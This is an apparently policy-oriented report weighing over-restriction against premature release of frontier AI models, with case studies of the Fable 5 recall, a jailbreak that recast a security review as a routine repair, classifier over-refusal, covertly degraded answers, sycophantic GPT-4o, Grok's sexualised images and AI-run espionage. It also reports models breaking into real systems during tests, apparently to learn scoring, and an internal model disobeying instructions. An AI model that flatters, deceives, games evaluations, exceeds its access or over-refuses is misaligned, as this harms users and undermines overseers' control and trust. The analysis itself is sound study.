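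Google had also found an AI system that broke into websites without a human directing it. When a software maker published a fix, the system compared the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. It then wrote an attack and used it on sites that had not yet installed the update. This is easier than finding a zero-day, because the changed lines show where the flaw is. Every fix from Project Glasswing, once published, can therefore help attackers against anyone who is slow to update.

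The FBI had issued an alert four days earlier about ARTEX, a free hacking kit that runs on other companies' AI models. Attackers using it had taken the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. They most often used cheap Chinese models. Neither Google nor the FBI is reported to have linked these attacks to Mythos Preview, and Google said the break-ins it described still relied on stolen passwords and outdated software.

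### Two readings of the same record

People who think Anthropic was right can point to tests by several independent groups, which found that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than any publicly available model. Attackers did serious damage in 2026 with weaker models, so they would probably have found a use for a stronger one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, called on governments to treat such models as an urgent national security risk.

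Sceptics can point out that maintainers have fixed few of the flaws Anthropic claimed to have found, that other models could already find many flaws, and that the release of GPT-5.5 passed without disaster. Attackers also managed without Mythos Preview, so withholding it may have prevented little. AISLE used public records of who had found which flaws to argue that the ability to defend software was "never locked inside Mythos in the first place".

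Some of the evidence usually cited against withholding Mythos Preview also supports withholding it. The small number of fixes is embarrassing for Anthropic, but if most of its findings are real, most of those flaws may still be open. Giving attackers a tool to find and exploit them would then be more dangerous than if maintainers had worked quickly. Attackers have succeeded with cheap models, which weakens the case for withholding Mythos Preview but also shows that some people are ready to misuse a better model.

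Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, so later events can't show for certain whether it was justified. Suppose someone thought that a general release had a 50% chance of leading to a disaster by December, and that restricting access would prevent nine in ten such disasters. If no disaster happened, that person should lower the 50% only to about 47%, because with access restricted, eight months without a disaster were likely even if a general release would have led to one. A general release would also have helped thousands of smaller organisations check their own software, and nobody knows how many attacks that would have stopped. The restriction also changed during this period, as Anthropic widened access and later released a public version, Claude Fable 5.

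### Predictions that would have helped

People could have learned more from predictions made in April than from explanations offered afterwards. VulnCheck came closest to making one when it wrote that month that Anthropic's promised report in July would be "the real tell". By the end of the summer, the public record contained about 200 confirmed and fixed flaws. Thousands would have shown that the sceptics were wrong about what the project could achieve. The low number counts against Anthropic's hopes for fast repairs, but not against its claim that the model was dangerous.

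Researchers could have addressed Epoch AI's main doubt by giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same programs and budget, and predicting in advance what share of the flaws each would find. If Opus 4.6 had found nearly as many, the surge in disclosures would have been due more to the spending than to the new model. The same kind of trial could test Fort's expectation that the gap in building exploits would narrow if small models could use tools.

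The best remaining test will come when anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview without restrictions. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at that level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. In July, AISI found that one leading open-weight model was about five months behind the best models in cybersecurity, but warned that this did not show how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

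If the number of exploited flaws then rises sharply, Anthropic's fear will look justified. If it doesn't, either the head start worked or there was never much to fear. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing programs that Project Glasswing had scanned and repaired with similar programs it had not. If the head start mattered, successful attacks should rise much more against the second group. Both sides would have to state their predictions in numbers before such a model arrives.

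## What does too much restriction cost?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos models, on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched the same day but offered only to a small number of trusted partners, and much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which did not return until 1 July. In the meantime its users had to use weaker models, and it is still unclear what danger, if any, the recall averted.

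### The recall of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order placing the models under export controls.

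The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, writes that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

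The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons to reporters instead. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the jailbreak had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If so, launching Fable 5 was close to releasing Mythos 5 to the public. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a source who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but the evidence for this is unknown.

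Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, while a source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Attitude is relevant because safeguards stay effective only if the developer repairs them quickly, but a slow response to a phone call doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

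### A breach of the safeguards or an added danger?

Amazon's researchers had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. Whether the failure gave an attacker anything new depends on what other models could already do.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the marginal risk of what Amazon had demonstrated was close to zero.

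Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it wanted its product back on sale. Some outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She has said that Anthropic is not paying her (*The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as an ordinary repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also calls it odd that the government acted over abilities that were not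 cutting-edge.

However, the jailbreak wasn't necessarily harmless just because weaker models could do the same work. If the flaws were easy to find, almost any model would find them, whether or not the jailbreak had also unlocked Fable 5's greater skill. To find out, testers would have to use the same jailbreak on a problem that only Mythos 5 can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published a test of this kind.

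The government's evidence is harder to assess because Amazon's report is not public. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site that drew on reporting by Politico. That might mean only that the agency confirmed that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not dispute. Government testers later examined both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did, their view is hard to reconcile with the claim that Fable 5 had given the public the full abilities of Mythos 5.

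Officials could not have known all this on the Friday. They had a report of a successful jailbreak on a model that shared its abilities with one Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. This was a good reason to restrict the suspicious type of request for a few days while testers tried the jailbreak on harder problems, but a weaker reason to make the whole model unavailable for almost three weeks, including to people who used it to write reports or analyse data. Sources told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that the government had hastily imposed a broad restriction when it needed a precise one.

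Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent such jailbreaks completely. Officials told Axios they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos or above. But the standard would eventually apply to every leading developer, because their models keep improving. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so governments can distinguish a minor breach from a dangerous one.

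### How a safety margin works

Fable 5 had refused the researchers' original request because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A classifier can't tell a program's maintainer from a thief when both ask for the program's flaws in the same words, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Lowering that threshold creates a safety margin, where the classifier blocks more harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

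Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With invented figures, two settings of the classifier might perform as follows:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 99,900 | 999 | 4,995 |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 3,996 more harmless ones. It is worth having only if letting one harmful request through does more damage than refusing about 444 harmless ones. That could easily be true of a request for help attacking a hospital network, but not of a request for facts anyone can find in a textbook.

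A wide margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says this happened with Amazon's jailbreak, and that it had given Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

To fix this, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how many more. The public therefore knows how well the fix works against one technique, but not how much it disrupts legitimate work. The fix may also have achieved little if the technique only gave access to work that weaker models do without restriction.

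Studies of other classifiers give some idea of how often safeguards wrongly refuse people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports tests of a system that Anthropic designed mainly to stop help with chemical and biological weapons. The system cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the share of ordinary users' requests that were refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a later version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 10 million requests, the first system would add 38,000 refusals, while the later version would make 5,000 refusals in all. Developers can therefore sometimes reduce false alarms without giving up protection.

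These averages hide the fact that nearly all the refusals fall on the few people who ask about subjects such as viruses. If 50,000 of the 10 million requests concerned biology and all 5,000 refusals were among them, one biology request in ten would be refused. The problem is probably worse in computer security, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Using *OR-Bench*, a test with 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

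Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In September, Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the updates were meant to address this and other complaints.

### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on help with building advanced AI. If someone asked for such help, such as with designing the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would answer, but Anthropic had deliberately made its answers worse than they could have been. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page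 system card but did not notify users when it affected their work.

A hidden limit helps the developer because it can be harder to get round than a refusal. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it works, but someone who gets a poor answer may not realise that the model is restricted. Anthropic argued that with the limit it avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms of use.

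For everyone else, the limit made the model's answers less trustworthy. An engineer who received bad advice couldn't tell whether the problem was hard, the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. A researcher comparing models might have published false results. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the company would have struggled to learn how many of those requests were legitimate, because users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

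Many AI researchers objected within hours of the launch, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. The next day Anthropic reversed the policy and apologised. It told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible. The limit remained in place, but users could now see when it applied to them.

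### Defenders, allies and everyone else without access

Moussouris and nearly 80 other security executives and experts asked the government to lift the export controls because they were worried about people who defend computer systems, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which described their open letter. During the recall, a hospital's security team lost access to Fable 5, while an attacker could still use an open-weight model.

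Defenders still had problems after Fable 5 came back. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the new classifier sends defensive work to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. Small organisations, which often have the weakest defences, therefore get the least help. Nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired as a result, and her company sells help with managing such flaws. Her claim that restrictions do nothing to slow attackers also goes too far, because in tests, Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than any public model at the time.

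Her historical examples, in which rules aimed at attackers hindered defenders, are more solid. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so browsers and websites used weaker codes that thieves could break. In 2013, an international agreement on arms exports extended its controls to "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that security teams might have needed an export licence before warning a foreign company about an attack in progress. Moussouris and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions.

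Restricting access also gives power to whoever decides who gets it. After the recall, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government now had "a de-facto licensing regime", although no law had created one. OpenAI soon told its staff that it would offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, and The Information connected that decision to the dispute. If officials can decide informally which companies may sell a model, they can favour companies they like. There is no proof that they did so here, and Sacks denied that the recall was related to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

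Other governments noticed how much they depended on a decision made in Washington. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that a country can be unplugged if others control its infrastructure. These governments may respond by building their own models. That would make them less dependent, but it would also mean more developers, any of which could publish a dangerous model.

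Leaving the decision to a company creates a similar problem. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that forcing a company to sell to its competitors has drawbacks too, but it describes the choice of who may use the most advanced models as a new form of power. For example, Anthropic continued to use its best model to develop AI while making it less useful to others for the same purpose. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai said this was the opposite of safe, because the leading company would go on advancing while everyone else fell further behind.

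### Open models held back

Supporters of open-weight release think caution also does harm by keeping open models behind the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers are converging on publishing the weights of older or weaker models and keeping the best ones on their own servers. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published its first open-weight language model in more than five years, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5 through its own service.

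A hospital that has a model's weights can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and a recall like Fable 5's would not have interrupted its work. Outside researchers can also examine the weights for hidden faults. AI Frontiers reports that developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show that people use open models heavily, but they don't measure how much people lose when the best open model is some months behind the best closed one.

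The article also relied on the claim that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, which was debatable in August 2025 and is no longer true in computer security. Its proposed rule, which has held up better, would permit open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce by less burdensome means. But the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction, which is risky when the release is irreversible. A delay of several months may be reasonable for a model with the skills of Mythos 5, because it gives maintainers time to repair their software, but it would be wasteful for a translation model.

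### What drug approval can teach

The losses from delaying AI are hard to measure because nobody can count the discoveries that a restricted model would have made possible. Economists have more evidence about delays to medicines, which governments have long kept off the market until companies have tested them.

The United States already required new drugs to be safe, and in 1962 it began to require proof that they worked. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman estimated what patients had lost because useful drugs never appeared, and subtracted what they had saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was roughly 6% of all spending on drugs. He argued that the law had saved patients fairly little because doctors had already tended to stop prescribing drugs that didn't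 work.

Other causes may explain part of the decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared drug research in the United States and Britain, which did not yet require the same proof. Research became less productive in both countries, but the fall was larger in the United States. Peltzman's result is also weak evidence about the value of safety testing. Under the older American rules, a government reviewer had already refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

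*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how strict drug trials should be. Regulators can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. By convention, a trial may give an ineffective drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing. Isakov and colleagues used data on the harm done by each disease to estimate the harm from both mistakes, then calculated the limit that minimized the expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, the best limit was about 28%. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was 1.2%, stricter than the convention.

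The 28% figure is the chance that a useless drug would pass the trial, not the share of approved drugs that would be useless. Patients with pancreatic cancer should accept that chance because a stricter trial would also reject more drugs that could save them. The break-even probability for AI restrictions comes from the same reasoning. A developer might reasonably accept weaker proof of safety before giving a model to cancer researchers than before letting the public use it to write jokes.

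The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug mostly harms the patient, who can weigh the risk and consent to it, whereas a model that helps an attacker harms strangers who never agreed to the risk. Attackers can also study a new safeguard and plan a way round it. Bacteria and tumours evolve but can't plan, so a trial predicts a drug's effects better than a test predicts misuse. Finally, a drug stays the same for decades, but an AI model would be obsolete before a careful two-year trial finished.

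AI restrictions may also do less harm than drug delays in one respect. A patient whose only effective drug is still in trials may have no alternative, but people who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and its replacement. That loss grows if regulators restrict every leading model at once. Peltzman's research is most relevant to that situation, since the 1962 law applied to the whole drug industry.

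### Keeping a model inside the company

Keeping the most powerful models for internal use would avoid some of these disputes. Anthropic and OpenAI are each debating this option, but Anthropic's spokesperson warned that it does not make a model safe. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the spokesperson also said the company has a responsibility to monitor both training and internal use.

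A model in internal use still acts on real systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release a model it calls "Model 2", but that its staff use it heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data. A model that writes a company's software needs access to that software, and any flaw it introduces may remain after the company retires the model. If the company trains its next model on data this one generated, the next model may learn the same faults. Internal models have also acted outside the company. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes one at OpenAI that posted its work publicly on GitHub instead of sending it to staff as instructed.

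Fewer outsiders can notice such problems. Amazon reported a Fable 5 jailbreak two days after the launch, although testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Outsiders cannot find jailbreaks in a model they cannot use, and customers cannot complain about its mistakes. The company has to rely more on its own tests just as those tests are becoming less useful. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' capabilities.

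Limiting a model to internal use therefore prevents only part of the expected harm. If 30% of the harm would come from the company's own use, withholding the model from the public can prevent at most 70%, while customers lose all the benefit of using it directly. The company can reduce the harm from its own use by limiting what the model may do without approval, giving independent testers access and cutting it off from the internet, as OpenAI now does when it trains its most advanced models.

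Restricting a model to internal use reduces some dangers more than others. If the company kept the pathogen model to itself, strangers could no longer ask it about viruses, and the company would mainly have to worry about theft and misuse by its own staff. It would gain much less by withholding a model that breaks out of test environments, because that model would still be running on the company's computers.

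## What does releasing too early cost?

The harm from a missed danger depends partly on whether the company can stop it by withdrawing the model. Bad advice and faked pictures can keep doing harm after a withdrawal, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. In 2026, several models did damage before their release.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

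OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch. A small group of users tried it and liked it, as one would expect if its fault was agreeing with them too much. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because the users' response was positive. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

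OpenAI had guidelines against sycophancy but no test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the published guidelines for its models had an entire section on the problem. If OpenAI had spent a few days finding out what had bothered its testers, it might have found the fault. The case supports treating an expert's unease, such as the biologist's fear of the pathogen model, as a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that unease alone should stop a launch, because OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

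By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose 100 million of them used the GPT‑4o update, and it led 1 in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful, such as giving up a medicine they needed. In that case, 1,000 people would have done so before the rollback. The 100 million and the 1 in 100,000 are invented, and the true number of people harmed could be far lower. Outsiders can't count such cases because the conversations were private.

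Delaying the release longer without users would not have revealed everything. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch, and promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the measurements looked good.

### Grok's images of real people

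Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

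The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children over 11 days. Its random sample of 20,000 images included 101 sexualised images of children. That rate implies about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, though sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group did not examine users' requests, so some of the pictures may show invented people. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images.

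Software for making such pictures already existed, but Grok made them easy to produce and gave them a large audience. One of the biggest forums for faked sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since a video takes more work than a picture. Comparing only what the tools could do might have made Grok's marginal risk seem small, so a developer estimating that risk also has to consider how many people will use a tool.

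X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ). On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly visible on X, and images from deleted posts could still be opened through their direct links, according to Engadget. X could eventually delete all of these images, but not the copies people had saved.

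The new limits also had gaps. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the content users made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. Reuters found that Grok kept sexualising pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

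heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, says that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that xAI ignored internal warnings and embraced sexualised material as part of a push for more users.

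These accounts rely largely on insiders, but the company could have checked the warnings in an afternoon by asking Grok to undress photographs of adult volunteers. X announced its block about two weeks after the surge began, so it could probably have had one ready at launch. The main loss to honest users would have been some harmless pictures of people in swimwear. Conger and colleagues estimate that each day without the block meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women, so even an imperfect block would have been worth having.

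Officials reacted quickly but have been slow to reach conclusions. Several countries banned Grok (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026), and others opened investigations. On 26 January, the European Commission announced an inquiry, partly into whether X had assessed the risks before it added Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's case was still open in December.

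In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom also opened an investigation in January. By October it had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional finding. Gaps in the law prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, though xAI restricted the app after Ofcom raised the issue.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Spies have misused hosted models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and closed accounts and notified victims over the next ten days.

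Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that investigators usually share to help others recognise the same attacker, and it had an interest in presenting its model and its monitoring as powerful. Anthropic also acknowledged in its report that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results. For readers outside the company, the degree of automation is therefore closer to a stated risk than a demonstrated harm.

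Even if Anthropic's figure is right, the share of the work that Claude did does not measure uplift. Skilled government hackers might have broken into the same organisations without Claude, only more slowly or with more staff. It is also unclear whether a later release would have helped. Many people already used Claude for programming, and withholding it would have taken a useful tool from them to slow down one group. Because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could detect the campaign and cut it off. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been monitoring its use.

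### Why nobody can recall open weights

If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering GPT-4o update, it could have published a corrected version a few days later, but nobody would have had to switch. The users who liked the update in testing might well have kept it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that worries about loss of control over AI, told the US government that there is probably no way to regain control over model weights once they are widely available (MIRI, 2024). Researchers have been working on models that run only on particular chips and on models that resist retraining. A developer would have to build in these protections before release, since they do nothing for weights that people already have. A company may also lose control of weights it never meant to publish, as Meta did when its first LLaMA model leaked.

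People can accidentally weaken an open model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which users did this while adapting models to their own needs, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

Open models also lag closed ones by less time than they used to. In early 2024, MIRI compared two models and guessed that the lag was about two years. A report by Epoch AI later that year, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated about four months. The methods differ, so the figures don't show exactly how fast the lag has shrunk. But if four months is right, a company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders roughly four months to prepare before anyone can download something similar, which is too little for maintainers who need two years to review a list of software flaws.

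### Greenblatt's case for tolerating open release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He wrote it after Anthropic had failed to rule out this danger for Claude Opus 4. He expects that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only hosted models with good safeguards had this ability. Even so, he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the deaths.

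Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some pandemics much worse than COVID. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people would attempt an attack.

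He does not think ordinary economic benefits could justify the deaths. At $1 million to $10 million per life, they would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to economic output than the same models would add as hosted services, and he doubts it would.

Greenblatt thinks open release would lower the risk of losing control of much more powerful AI later. Researchers outside the companies can retrain an open model, study it without its refusals and examine its internal workings. Open models also let the public see what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and expects takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release would make up for its 100,000 deaths if it prevented just one in 16,000 of those expected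 later deaths.

However, the same arithmetic makes his conclusion fragile. If open release increased the later danger by one part in 16,000, it would double the loss instead. Release might increase the danger by helping more groups to advance AI, as he acknowledges, or by giving a government like North Korea's a model it could not have built, as one commenter suggests. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the answer depends on judging whether openness makes powerful AI safer.

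A stronger reply is that the world could get most of the benefit without the deaths. Another commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, and said these researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could publish small models trained without virology data and give vetted researchers controlled access to the large ones. Greenblatt writes that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. This reply depends on companies granting that access, including to researchers who criticise them.

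Greenblatt describes open release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He does not campaign for it and thinks only that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it. He wants developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the danger by half or more, and wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders and customers. He thinks serious screening could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability.

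He would also change his mind about more capable models. He writes that open release would probably be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or copy themselves and survive on their own. METR found that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This is a different measure, but it suggests that the best closed models may already have passed his first threshold. If open models are about four months behind, his argument could soon count against releasing them.

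### Harm before release

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks) had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, did not find out until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Detailed reports followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

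On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April, more than three months before the disclosure. One model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In another incident in 2026, an AI system under test reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission.

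A model can be at its most dangerous during testing, because testers switch off safeguards and push it as hard as they can when they know least about it. The developer therefore has to decide before the first test what the model can connect to, who watches it and what would make them stop. The isolation should match what the model might be able to do, since testers don't yet know what it can do. A model cut off from the internet may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, but testers can reproduce many services on their own machines.

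Developers should also agree in advance how soon they will warn anyone whose systems a model has entered. An organisation that learns of a break-in three months later has been unable to look for damage or fix the weakness that allowed it during that time.

### What waiting would have prevented

The case for restriction is strongest for Grok, since xAI could have confirmed the danger before launch and blocked most of it with little effort. The GPT-4o update probably needed only a few more days of testing, followed by a trial with volunteers who knew that OpenAI was looking for faults. Withholding it for months would have achieved little more, because repeating the existing tests could still have missed the flattery, and OpenAI also needed to learn how people used the update.

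These cases are also a biased sample. People investigated them because something went wrong, while a launch that went ahead despite a tester's doubts and caused no trouble rarely makes the news. Nobody can tell from these cases how often a warning before launch turns out to be right. Developers could find out by recording every objection staff raise before a launch, including those they overrule, and checking a year later what happened.

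## What rules do overseers use, and how well do they weigh the evidence?

When someone objects to a planned launch, managers can usually consult a safety policy that the company wrote before the model existed. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one.

### If-then commitments

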